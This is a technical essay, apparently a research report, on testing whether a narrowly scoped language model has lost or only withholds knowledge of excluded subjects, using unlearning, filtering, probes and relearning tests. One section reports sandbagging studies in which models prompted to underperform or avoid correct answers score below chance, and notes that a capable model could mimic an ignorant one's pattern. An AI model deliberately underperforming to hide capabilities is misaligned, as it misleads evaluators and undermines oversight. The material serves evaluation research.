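The gate's accuracy can be misleading too. Delcourt and colleagues report that the best classifiers sorted STEM from non-STEM questions with over 90% accuracy. Suppose 20 of every 100 questions are about STEM. A gate that rejects 10 of those 20 and makes no other mistake is 90% accurate, but it blocks half the questions the assistant is meant to answer.

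### What limits this evidence

The original models' STEM scores are 48% and 33% in the main text but 50.7% and 38.2% in the appendix of the same write-up. With the main text's lower scores, the estimated rejection rates would be 9% and 39% instead of 14% and 47%.

Some scores in excluded domains also rose after scoping. With the two-step prompt, the 3B model's social science score went from 59.4% to 65.3%. Rejection alone can't raise a score, since a rejected question counts as wrong and an accepted one goes to the same model. Something else must have changed between the two runs, such as the prompt's wording or the choice of questions.

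The rise of 5.9 points is unlikely to be luck if the researchers used the whole test. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) puts MMLU's test set at 14,042 questions, with a standard error below half a percentage point on the total score. For a score on a quarter of those questions, the standard error would be about 0.8 points, still far less than the rise. That study's title also supports the idea that a system prompt can change accuracy without causing any refusals.

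With the 1B model, the two-step prompt lowered all four scores. Estimated with the same ratio, the model's rejection rate was about 29% in both STEM and the humanities. The model was apparently rejecting questions without much regard to subject, but a tester who looked only at the humanities might have seen some success.

The fine-tuning, like the gate, used examples from all the excluded groups, so neither tests a held-out domain. The researchers describe their design as quite small compared with what a rigorous test would need, and results from two models in one family can't show how larger models behave.

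### When the excluded scores stay flat

A flat score most naturally suggests that the scoping failed. New questions from the domains the model was trained to reject can show whether it failed everywhere or only in held-out domains. If the scoped model fails those questions but still answers questions about law, which it never trained on, the scoping didn't generalize. If it answers both, the scoping failed even in the trained domains. The fine-tuned 3B model is an example of the second case, because its scores were flat even in domains it had trained on.

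The scoping may also have worked without the test showing it. If a tester had run MMLU on the 3B model in the standard way, comparing only the letters A to D, and had left the gate out, the humanities score would have been 67.0%, the same as before scoping.

The same thing can happen when the refusal comes from the model itself. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) examined models trained to unlearn the hazardous biology in WMDP. A model trained to say "I don't know" often refused open-ended questions but still chose the correct option on many multiple-choice questions. Gu and colleagues call this "masked knowledge".

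Two ways of scoring multiple-choice answers can lead to different verdicts. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), researchers briefly retrained unlearned models to see whether the knowledge would return. Accuracy returned to the original model's level when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but not when they compared those of the full answer texts. A tester with a flat letter score should therefore run the complete system, including the gate, and read what it writes before concluding that the scoping failed.

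Shortcuts can also keep a score flat. If the original model got most of its marks from clues in the options, removing its knowledge of the subject won't change the score much. Such clues can be enough even when a model answers correctly in every order of the options. Farrell and colleagues found that a small Gemma model answered 172 of WMDP's biology questions correctly in all 24 possible orders. When they removed the questions and left only the options, it still chose the correct option in all 24 orders for 39 of the 172, and in at least 20 orders for 72.

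Some of those options were phrases such as "All of the above" or "Both A and B", which are usually correct in this set. The model tended to choose them whatever the other options were, and it chose "All of the above" even when shuffling had put it first. Shuffling the options therefore doesn't detect every shortcut. The tester has to remove the questions and see whether the score falls.

The remaining explanation is that the original model was already close to chance. The 1B model's STEM score was only 8 or 13 points above the 25% chance level, depending on which baseline is correct, and its scores in some subjects may have been lower still. The tester should check this explanation first because it is the easiest to check, requiring only the original model's score in each subject.

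### When a score falls to chance

Unlearning researchers often treat chance-level accuracy as the goal. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024), for example, counts accuracy close to 25% on WMDP and selected MMLU subjects as successful unlearning. A model that knows nothing about a subject should score about 25%, unless the options contain clues, but several other kinds of model should also score about 25%.

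The score also has to be close to 25%, and how close depends on the number of questions. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) accepts anything up to about 35% as possible guessing, because luck could plausibly produce such a score on its smallest set, which has only about 184 questions. But such a score doesn't prove that the model is guessing. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, a score of 33% means it knows about 11% of the answers.

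#### One letter for everything

A model that always answers A gets about a quarter of the questions right if A is the correct letter about a quarter of the time. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) tested whether small models preferred a particular answer or a particular letter by shuffling the options. Eleven of the 13 models kept answering A.

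Scoping could create or strengthen a habit of picking one letter without removing any knowledge. The tester can find this habit by counting how often the model picks each letter. To confirm it, they can ask every question four times, moving each option one place along each time. A model that always answers A gets each question right exactly once in the four rounds. For a model that guesses at random, the number of correct answers varies from question to question. A model that knows the answer mostly gets it right wherever it appears.

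#### Broken format or broken model

A model may also have lost the ability to handle multiple-choice questions, or most of its abilities. *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides useful comparisons. The paper's own method, Cus-Prun, scores each neuron on text for the desired model's language, domain and task, such as English, medicine and question answering. It deletes only neurons that matter little to all three.

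The table compares Cus-Prun with methods that prune without regard to any intended use. LLM-Pruner removes groups of connected weights that seem unimportant, and SliceGPT replaces each weight matrix with a smaller one. All the methods removed 25% of Llama3-8B. The summarization column shows word overlap with a reference summary, and the other columns show accuracy in percent.

| Version | MMLU | Math word problems | Medical multiple choice | Sentiment of product reviews | Medical summaries |
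|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1 | 58.3 | 51.8 | 95.9 | 76.6 |
| LLM-Pruner | 24.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 62.2 |
| SliceGPT | 24.2 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 53.7 | 7.3 |
| Cus-Prun | 54.7 | 37.0 | 42.9 | 87.6 | 68.4 |

LLM-Pruner and SliceGPT left the model with the same MMLU score, just below chance. The SliceGPT model had also lost most of its ability on product reviews and medical summaries. It failed almost everywhere, so its MMLU score is not evidence of a selective loss. Viewed alone, that score would have looked like perfect scoping to someone who wanted a model that could only judge product reviews.

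LLM-Pruner's model, by contrast, kept most of its ability to judge sentiment and summarize, averaging 54.7 on three summarization and classification tasks, compared with 57.0 for the original model. Yet it scored 0.0 on medical multiple choice, where even blind guessing should get some questions right, probably because it had stopped giving answers that the scoring program could recognize. If so, its 24.2% on MMLU may also reflect trouble with the format and understate its knowledge.

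(The comparison is hard on LLM-Pruner, which normally includes further training after pruning. Zhao and colleagues tested it before that step, so that none of the methods had any retraining.)

If a biology model scores 25% on four-option law questions, which is chance level, the best control is a set of biology questions in the same format. A good score on those rules out both a general failure of the model and a general inability to handle the format. If the biology score is low too, the tester should ask the model to explain some biology in its own words. A correct explanation would indicate that the problem is with the multiple-choice format rather than a broader loss of ability.

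Cus-Prun passes this control but would fail as a scoping method. It preserved the specialized abilities fairly well, but it also kept 78% of the model's advantage over guessing on MMLU, by the retained-ability formula. After losing 45% of its parameters, the model still scored 48.4%. Zhao and colleagues count this as a strength because they wanted to preserve general abilities.

#### Refusals that look like guesses

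The biology control doesn't rule out that a scoped model refuses or produces nonsense only on excluded questions. Under four-letter scoring, such a model must still choose a letter, so it can score near 25%.

Adding a refusal to the options can show this. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to WMDP biology questions and compared the probabilities of the full option texts. The original model chose the refusal 12.4% of the time. The model chose it 62.5% of the time after unlearning with RMU and 94.2% after unlearning with NPO, a method that lowers the probability of the original answers. The remaining choices were spread fairly evenly over the other four options.

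The NPO model may have chosen the apology 94.2% of the time simply because it was the only option without any biology in it. Training had made biology answers less probable. The same model often wrote gibberish in reply to open questions, so the 94.2% is not good evidence that it recognized its own ignorance.

A good test for this, from Gu and colleagues, is to keep the extra option in the same place but replace its text with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California". A model that chose the option because it meant "I don't know" should stop choosing it. In their experiments, models trained with methods like NPO often chose the refusal, even though the training had severely damaged their general knowledge. When the researchers also shuffled the extra option among the five positions, the high rates dropped toward chance, because the models had mostly been choosing a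 position.

Gu and colleagues asked unlearned models about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because it could cause heart problems. The RMU model invented a description of the drug, and the NPO model repeated odd symbols. A model that does either could score low on a multiple-choice test, but only the invented description is likely to mislead users.

#### Signs of ignorance

Once the tester has ruled out these faults, ignorance is the most likely explanation for a chance-level score. The evidence for ignorance is stronger if the model can answer a question only after the prompt supplies the missing fact. Even then, the weights may still contain the fact in a form that ordinary questions don't bring out. Checking for this takes other methods, such as reading the model's internal activations.

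### When a score falls below chance

Psychologists have long used below-chance scores to catch people who fake an impairment. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced-choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability. In more than ten trials, Tsuji showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set every time. Someone who couldn't tell would have a (1/2)^10 probability, or about 0.1%, of being wrong ten times in a row. The suspect must have known which set was worth more to be wrong so reliably.

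A below-chance score on a forced-choice test is evidence that someone is faking an impairment, but a chance-level score doesn't rule out faking. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, point out that many people faking an impairment deliberately answer at random, so they score at chance, like people with a real impairment.

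#### Rejection or avoidance

The same reasoning applies to a language model only if it answers the questions. The gated 3B model scored 0.6% in the humanities, far below chance, because it rejected questions, not because it avoided the right answers.

To tell refusals from wrong answers, a tester should split the score into the share of questions answered and the accuracy on those answers. Suppose two models each get 7 of 100 law questions right. One refused 90 questions and got 7 of the other 10 right, so it blocks most law questions but lets a few through. The other answered all 100 and got 93 wrong. Random guessing would almost never score that low, so the tester needs another explanation.

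#### What avoidance looks like in a model

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested whether models that deliberately do badly can be caught in the same way as Tsuji's suspect. The experiment used three small models and questions from MMLU-Pro with ten options, so the chance level was 10%. There were 500 questions in each of four subjects: physics, law, psychology and economics. One prompt told the model to underperform on purpose, and another told it to pick the option least likely to be correct. The economics results are typical:

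| Model | Normal prompt | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |

When told to pick the least likely option, Qwen answered about 4 of roughly 167 questions correctly, compared with about 17 expected from random guessing. Scoring this far below chance requires some ability to identify the correct option. A similar score after scoping would therefore be strong evidence of leakage, but a tester who assumes that lower is always better would mistake it for success.

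The instruction to underperform did not push the score significantly below chance in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject. It had little effect on Qwen and Phi. Llama scored worse because it chose E or F in 58% of its answers, regardless of the question. On physics questions where E was correct, the instruction raised Llama's accuracy by about 33 points.

Hidden knowledge therefore doesn't always produce a below-chance score. The Llama model could have correctly answered many of the questions it got wrong, but its score in law fell to 15.6%, which is still not far above chance. The change in which answer letters it chose was more informative than its accuracy. Cacioli suggests comparing how often a model chooses each letter before and after the suspected change, which is easy to do with an original model and a scoped one.

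Cacioli's questions all kept their options in a fixed order, so the cluster on E and F could partly reflect which answers were there. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) follows up by shuffling the options to see whether the cluster stays with the letters or moves with the answers. It also warns that a capable enough model could imitate both the accuracy and the letter pattern of an ignorant one.

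#### Could scoping cause avoidance?

Most scoping methods don't train a model to avoid correct answers, but some could do so by accident. NPO and similar methods lower the probability of the original answers. If a developer applied them to excluded questions, the model might learn to recognize the correct option and rank it last, which would require keeping the knowledge the developer wanted to remove.

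A tester who already has the probabilities of the four answer letters needs little extra work to check whether the model is avoiding correct answers. They count how often the correct letter is the least probable one, and repeat the count with the options in several orders to cancel out any preference for a letter. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge ranks the correct option last about a quarter of the time, while a model that avoids it does so much more often. In the second case, anyone could often recover the correct answer by choosing the option the model ranks last.

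A below-chance score can also have more ordinary causes. Llama3-8B scored 7.9% on MMLU after Zhao and colleagues removed about 44% of it with ShortGPT, a method that deletes whole layers. They report that the pruned model could hardly produce meaningful answers, so most of its replies probably counted as wrong because they contained no usable choice. A model that habitually answers A can also score below 25% in a subject where A is seldom correct. In a subject with 100 questions, a score a few points below 25% may just be bad luck.

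Tempting wrong options can also cause a below-chance score, and they are harder to rule out. A model that has lost the details of tax law but kept some popular misconceptions could score below chance on questions written to catch those misconceptions. One check is to give the same questions to a small general model that never learned much tax law. If it also scores below chance and chooses the same wrong options, the questions are the more likely cause.

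### From pattern to check

The table lists the causes of each pattern and a check that can distinguish each cause from the others. Several causes can occur together, so the other checks are still needed after one comes back positive.

| Score in the excluded domain | Possible cause | Check | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | The original model was near chance | Look up its score in each subject | It had little to lose |
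| Flat | Clues in the options | Remove the questions, for both models | Both scores barely fall |
| Flat | The scoring skips the gate or the refusals | Run the complete system and read its replies | Many refusals appear |
| Flat | The scoping never took hold | Ask new questions from the rejected domains | The model answers them too |
| Flat | The scoping didn't generalize | Ask new questions from the rejected domains | It fails them but answers held-out ones |
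| Chance | One favorite letter | Count the letters and rotate the options | The letter stays the same |
| Chance | Broken format | Ask target-domain questions with and without options | It fails only with options |
| Chance | Broken model | Ask target-domain questions with and without options | It fails both ways |
| Chance | Hidden refusals | Add a refusal option, then replace its text | It chooses the refusal but not the irrelevant sentence |
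| Chance | Missing or well-hidden knowledge | State the needed fact in the prompt | It can now answer |
| Below chance | Refusals counted as errors | Score only the answered questions | Accuracy is well above chance |
| Below chance | Unreadable replies | Read a sample of the replies | Many contain no choice |
| Below chance | A favorite letter that is seldom correct | Rotate the options | The score returns to about 25% |
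| Below chance | Tempting wrong options | Test a model that never knew the subject | It makes the same mistakes |
| Below chance | Avoidance of the right answer | Find the least probable option in several orders | It is usually the correct one |
| Higher than before | Different prompts or questions in the two runs | Repeat both runs under the same conditions | The rise disappears |

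## Whether the knowledge is gone or only withheld

A biology model that scores 25% on law questions may have lost all its knowledge of law (removal), or it may still have all of that knowledge but no longer use it in its answers (suppression).

GRAM, a training method from *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), adds small modules to every layer of a model, beside a large core that learns general knowledge. Text with a label such as "virology" updates only the virology module, so most of the model's virology collects there. After training, the developer can withhold that knowledge by switching the module off or remove it by deleting the module. The remaining calculations are identical, so both versions get the same score on any test. But the developer can restore virology to the first version by changing a setting, as with the privilege levels of Rauba and colleagues, and to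 the second only by training it again.

### Why a low score fits both

The argument that a score can't settle the matter has four steps:

1. A test score depends only on a model's outputs, whether the tester reads its replies or compares the probabilities of the answer letters.
2. The outputs depend on the knowledge in the weights and on the calculations that turn this knowledge into an answer.
3. A change to those calculations alone can make a knowledgeable model give the same outputs as an ignorant one.
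4. A tester should therefore expect a low score in both cases.

Step 1 only describes how testing works. Step 2 follows from the network's layered structure, since a later layer can steer the reply toward a refusal even after an early layer has retrieved a rule of law.

Step 3 is easier to dispute. Suppression is often incomplete, and a more varied test can detect it. For example, the unlearned models declined open-ended questions but still chose the right answers to multiple-choice ones. But this works only when the outputs show signs of suppression, and switching off a GRAM module produces no such signs.

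Knowledge that never affects an answer still matters to a tester, even if a skeptic might not call it knowledge. The model learns the subject faster if someone trains it further, and the knowledge returns if someone lifts the restriction.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Most methods for narrowing a model start with one that already knows the excluded subjects. In his 2023 research agenda, Stephen Casper, who later worked on *Deep Ignorance*, argued that ordinary fine-tuning rarely removes such knowledge. A model acquires most of what it knows during pretraining, and fine-tuning then corrects only what it writes. A model trained not to answer questions about law can meet that requirement by withholding its answers, so the training gives it no reason to lose the knowledge. Casper also cited studies of models' internal workings, which had found that fine-tuning adds something like a thin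 wrapper around mechanisms that stay mostly the same.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this under conditions that favored fine-tuning. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on text in both languages. The training minimized the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ:

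$$D = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here *p*(*t*) and *q*(*t*) are the probabilities that the oracle and the imitating model, respectively, give to the next token *t*. *D* is zero only if these probabilities are equal for every token. In the experiment *D* fell close to zero, so the bilingual model behaved almost exactly like a model that had never read Korean.

The researchers also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the same oracle. They then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, which kept addition and subtraction and dropped multiplication and division.

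This is strong support for Casper's conclusion, because no realistic fine-tuning has a perfect example to imitate. His reason may be incomplete, however. Circuit breakers and RMU train a model's internal vectors directly, and models treated with them also regain the lost knowledge quickly. The starting weights seem to matter more than whether the training acts on words or on vectors. (The models in this experiment had only 100 million parameters, and Korean is easier to separate from English than law is from biology.)

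### Reading the answer from the model's activations

Since outputs can't settle the question, a tester can look inside the model with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one of its internal vectors. The tester runs each law question through the scoped model once with each answer option attached, and saves the vector *h* from a chosen layer. The probe computes

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

and training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that correct options get higher scores than incorrect ones. On new questions, the highest-scoring option is the probe's choice. If the probe is right 60% of the time and the model only 25%, the vectors appear to contain information that the model isn't using.

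The probe may have learned the answers itself. In a model such as Llama-3-8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, enough for a linear probe to fit almost any labeling of a few hundred vectors, including a random one. Its accuracy on the training questions is therefore no evidence that the model still has the knowledge. Accuracy on new questions is better evidence, but those questions may depend on the same few rules as the training questions, or the probe may have learned that correct options tend to be longer.

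A tester can check for this by training an identical probe on a model that never learned law. If that probe also reaches 58%, there is little sign of hidden knowledge in the scoped model. The tester should also repeat the procedure with the questions removed, since any accuracy that remains comes from the answer options.

The probe also has to predict the correct answer, not just the topic, because a model can represent that a question is about contract law without having any knowledge of it. The gate that Delcourt and colleagues built on Llama 3.2 uses internal vectors too, but it predicts only whether a question is about STEM.

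A failed probe is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. The information may be in another layer, in a form that a weighted sum can't pick out, or in weights that aren't used to process the question. For example, if a developer switches off GRAM's virology module, the internal vectors contain nothing from it, so a probe would not detect the knowledge stored in its weights.

### Asking for the same fact in another form

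A tester can also ask for the same fact in several forms, such as a multiple-choice question, a sentence to complete, an open question, a question in another language, or a practical case. Suppose a scoped model fails a multiple-choice question on consideration, the rule in English and American law that a promise usually binds only if the other side gives something in return. The tester then describes a man who promised his neighbor a free car and changed his mind, and asks whether the neighbor can enforce the promise. If the model answers no and explains the rule, the knowledge was still in the model.

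A bare "no" would be much weaker evidence. A model that guesses gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, and common sense may help with this one. A reworded question can also give away part of the answer. The tester can estimate both effects by asking a model that never learned law the same questions.

Two methods can rank differently depending on the form of the question. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breakers lowered scores on hazardous biology slightly more than filtering the training text did when the models could see the answer options. When the models could not see the options, filtering lowered scores slightly more, bringing them to chance.

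A model that lacks knowledge should fail however the question is asked. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models on text with the medical content removed. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They also did badly on open questions of the kind people type into a search engine, where a language model rated their answers about a tenth as correct as those of a model trained on the full text, and about a quarter as relevant and coherent.

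A model's failure on every form of a question doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed, since a thorough restriction could have the same effect. Adding the missing fact to the prompt can help distinguish the two. In a test of 1,000 questions, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use a passage that contained the answer, but models with circuit breakers often failed even with the passage. Missing knowledge alone doesn't explain those failures, because a model that lacked the fact but could read the passage would have found the answer.

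### How fast the model relearns

The remaining measure is how much training the model needs to get back to its old score. A tester might train a biology model on ten million tokens of law and see its law score climb from 25% to 50%. A model that had never known any law would also improve with this training, so the tester can conclude little about whether the old knowledge has come back until they know how much such a model would have gained from the same text.

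The comparison can be put as a head start:

$$\text{head start} = 1 - \frac{\text{text the scoped model needs}}{\text{text the never-trained model needs}}$$

Both amounts measure the text needed to reach the original model's performance on the subject. The head start should be zero if the knowledge was removed, and a value near 1 means that most of it was probably still there.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of trying to remove biology knowledge from 254-million-parameter models trained on English Wikipedia. RMU is applied after training. Two filters are applied before training; the weak one leaves out articles classified as biology, and the strict one also leaves out medicine, chemistry and earth science. The paper's own method, SGTM, reserves a small part of the network for biology, lets labeled biology text update only that part, and sets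 that part to zero after training.

| Method | Biology text needed to return to the baseline | Head start over the strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens | 86% |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens | 8% |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens | 0% |
| SGTM | 92 million tokens | 0% |

The other rows are needed to judge whether 13 million tokens is a lot. They show that RMU left most of the biology easy to recover, while deleting SGTM's reserved weights worked about as well as never training the model on the articles.

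The gap between the two filters also affects which comparison model to use. The weakly filtered model had been trained on medicine and chemistry, and it needed 7 million fewer tokens of biology. A comparison model should therefore have all the knowledge that the scoped model retains. If it has less, it will learn more slowly, and the scoped model will seem to have a head start that doesn't come from hidden knowledge.

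Slow relearning can also mislead, because a damaged model may learn everything slowly. One check is to train both models on a subject that neither has seen, such as the rules of an invented game. If the scoped model also learns that slowly, its slow progress in law isn't evidence of removal. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can also change the result. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and compared the models at the rate that brought back the most knowledge.

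Further training on unrelated text can also help show whether knowledge is gone or only withheld. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on general Wikipedia text, the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change, but the circuit-breaker models' scores rose quickly. The text had little or no information about the subject and can hardly have taught them the answers, so most of the knowledge that returned must already have been in their weights.

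### Models that never learned the material

The comparison needs a model that truly lacks knowledge of one subject but is otherwise normal, which usually means training one from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* did this with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, a size large enough to answer a fair share of exam questions.

O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on ordinary text and others on filtered versions of the same text, with the same architecture and settings. Their strong filter rejected every document that contained two or more terms from a list of about 6,000 that are rare outside writing on hazardous biology. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase. The weak filter differed only in the final phase, where a classifier rechecked the rejected documents and restored some, reducing the share removed to about 5%. They trained every model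 on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models didn't get less training.

General scores barely changed, although O'Brien and colleagues report a slight fall on MMLU with the strong filter. They then tested relearning by training the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific papers on the filtered subjects. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still finished below the unfiltered model's original score. The circuit-breaker model regained that score early in the training. This was a demanding test of the filters because the exam questions came from the same kind of papers.

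The filtered models are a good example of removal, and the circuit-breaker model is a good example of suppression. Removal doesn't mean that a model can never learn the subject again, since the filtered models did learn it when retrained, only without a head start. O'Brien and colleagues claim that filtering makes a model resistant to retraining, but they don't expect it to withstand unlimited amounts of good text.

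A filtered model usually still knows something about the subject that was filtered out. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens, where O'Brien and colleagues had removed whole documents, because a harmless article may contain one medical sentence. They then estimated how much computing power an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as badly as theirs did. For the largest model, it was about 1/7,000 of what they had used, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both models could be said to have "never learned medicine", but the document-filtered one knew a good deal more of it, so a scoped model's head start would look smaller when measured against that one.

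Their experiment also comes closer than most to the hard case, where the field to remove borders the field to keep. They wanted to remove medicine and keep biology, and found no noticeable loss on MMLU's biology questions. But the line between the two depends on how they labeled subjects. They counted anatomy, virology and medical genetics as medicine, and a biology model would need all three.

### Distillation after unlearning

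Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer who already has a model. Lee and colleagues used their observations with Korean to look for a way to get the same result after training. If the old weights hold the hidden knowledge, the developer can discard them.

An ordinary unlearning method first suppressed the unwanted ability in a model. A new network with random weights was then trained to imitate that model's outputs on general training text, a process called distillation. Because the suppressed model rarely shows the ability in its outputs, the new network has little chance to learn it.

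They tried this with three unlearning methods, on both the language and arithmetic tasks. The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the models that had only gone through unlearning, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic. A distilled model can only be as good as the one it imitates, and before distillation the RMU model still had 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, and only 62% on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep. The figures for the best method were 1.3% and 80%.

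Training a new network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, mixes the suppressed model's weights with random noise:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

*N* is random noise, *β* sets its size, and *α* sets how much of the old model to discard. With *α* at 0 nothing changes, and with both *α* and *β* at 1 the network starts again from random weights. After the damage, the network learns to imitate the suppressed model. More damage made the suppressed knowledge slower to relearn, but repairing the network took more computing power. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computing power, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text.

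Results were less impressive on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, tested with WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. UNDO always slowed relearning, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and some rival methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little text, about 0.015% of the amount used in its original training. If they are right, a developer with more text and computing power would see a smaller drop in the MMLU score.

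### Sorting erasure from suppression by activation signatures

Relearning tests take time, so a measure that could distinguish erasure from suppression without retraining would be useful. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) proposes one, along with a new unlearning method. The method is meant to make a model forget particular people and other real entities, partly to meet legal rights to erasure.

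Their method begins with prompts about one subject: direct questions, requests for context, yes-or-no questions, requests for an explanation, and prompts with false information. They record the model's activations on these prompts, average them, and subtract the average for artificial vectors made from random noise. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the subject's activation signature *d*. A small added component then changes each internal vector *h* to

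$$h' = h + \alpha \langle h, d \rangle d$$

where ⟨*h*, *d*⟩ is the amount of *h* that points along *d*. With *α* at its starting value of −1, this removes that part of the vector and leaves the rest alone. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *d* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Further training then teaches the model to behave this way without the added component.

They judge the outcome by combining two measurements. Leakage is the share of prompts on which the model still produces the subject's name. EL10 summarizes how much probability the model gives to the name in the first steps of its reply. They classify low leakage with an EL10 below 1 as true erasure, low leakage with a higher EL10 as obfuscation (their word for suppression), and leakage above 5% as instability.

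| Model | Leakage | EL10 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.020 | Erasure |
| Llama 8B | 0% | 0.066 | Erasure |
| Mistral 3B | 0% | 0.064 | Erasure |
| Qwen 14B | 0% | 0.038 | Erasure |
| Qwen 8B | 3.33% | 11.03 | Obfuscation |
| DeepSeek 8B | 0% | 6.19 | Obfuscation |
| Llama 3B | 0% | 3.06 | Obfuscation |
| Qwen 3B | 6.67% | 0.028 | Instability |
| DeepSeek 3B | 13.33% | 33.20 | Instability |

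EL10 catches a difference that leakage misses. DeepSeek 8B never produced the name, but it gave it far more probability at the start of its replies than Mistral 7B did. A tester who read only the replies would have judged the two equally successful.

"Erasure" is too strong a word. The signatures guide the unlearning, but the classification rests on output probabilities, which a model can also suppress. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model matched the probabilities of a model that had never read Korean, yet still had a large head start in relearning Korean. The same objection applies to Mahmood and colleagues' best result, which is on TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark. Their model scores 0.99 for forgetting, close to the 1.00 of a model retrained without the material, but this is a match in behavior, and they did no relearning test.

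The details of the classification are also shaky. Mahmood and colleagues write that standard models (Llama and Mistral) show erasure at every size, but their table lists Llama 3B under obfuscation. When they left out parts of the training for Llama 8B, they labeled one version as obfuscation and another as unstable, although both had leakage below 5% and an EL10 below 1. All the leakage figures are multiples of one in 30, so each model may have answered as few as 30 prompts. In that case, Qwen 8B's 3.33% and Qwen 3B's 6.67% differ by only one answer containing the name. Each model also had only one run.

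A relearning test is worth running only if EL10 is low, because a high EL10 is already reason to call the result suppression.

### Filters for passive scoping

*On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks*, a thesis by Hernandez, is the exception among these studies because it concerns passive scoping. It compares sparse-autoencoder filters with prompting and with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Hernandez reports that the filters increase safety relative to both but could still be improved.

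Passive scoping was safer than a prompt, which is useful, but that result concerns how the model behaves. Its filter changes the activations as they pass through the network but leaves in place the weights that store the law and history, so even an effective filter only suppresses that knowledge. It may not suppress all of it, since Farrell and colleagues saw only a weak effect when they set a few features to zero.

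### From unlearning to a biology-only model

All the other experiments here are active scoping. They remove knowledge of Korean, multiplication, medicine, biology or a person, and keep the rest. A biology-only model has to lose almost everything except biology, and not all of these results will carry over to it.

The finding that fine-tuning withholds knowledge rather than removing it probably also applies to models narrowed to one domain. It depends on starting from weights that contain the knowledge, not on the excluded part being small. A developer who fine-tunes a general model to answer only biology questions starts from such weights. Until a relearning test shows otherwise, a tester should assume that the resulting model still knows law.

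The relearning figures carry over less well to a model narrowed to biology. Shilov and colleagues compared models that differed in one subject but were all trained on the rest of Wikipedia. A model that had really lost everything outside biology might relearn law more slowly than one that lacked only law, because it would also lack the history, politics and everyday facts that make legal texts easier to follow. The right comparison would be a model of the same size trained only on biology and supporting material, but none of these studies trained one. The public models from *Deep Ignorance* aren't a substitute, because they were trained on plenty of law.

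A tester could estimate whether the scoped model still has its knowledge of law by writing a fictional legal code about as complicated as the real one and measuring how fast the model learns each. If it learns the real law far faster, it probably still has some of that knowledge. The estimate would be rough, because real law also fits better with everything else the model has read, which could make it easier to learn even if the knowledge were gone.

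In the unlearning experiments, the researchers chose the subject to remove and usually had text or labels for it. A passively scoped model, by contrast, may refuse questions in a held-out domain such as law only because it learned a general rule from rejected questions on history and cookery. That training could have weakened its knowledge of history while leaving its knowledge of law intact, so a relearning result for history can't replace one for law.

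As tested, filtering and GRAM keep everything that doesn't match a list of unwanted topics. Both would need to be changed to train only on text that a classifier accepts as biology or as supporting material. Michaud and colleagues' results on artificial tasks suggest that a model trained this way may fail to learn some of the skills it needs. Distillation looks easier to adapt, because a developer could train a new network to imitate the original model on biology text alone. The new network would never receive the original's answers about law. But it might be worse at biology than a pruned model, as Michaud and colleagues' tentative comparison suggests.

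### When withholding is enough

Some people who narrow a model don't need to remove its other knowledge. A shop that runs its bot on its own website controls every request and reply, so if the bot reliably declines legal questions, paying to remove legal knowledge from its weights would waste money. O'Brien and colleagues, who favor removal, accept that suppression is at least plausible when users reach a model only through a service its developer monitors.

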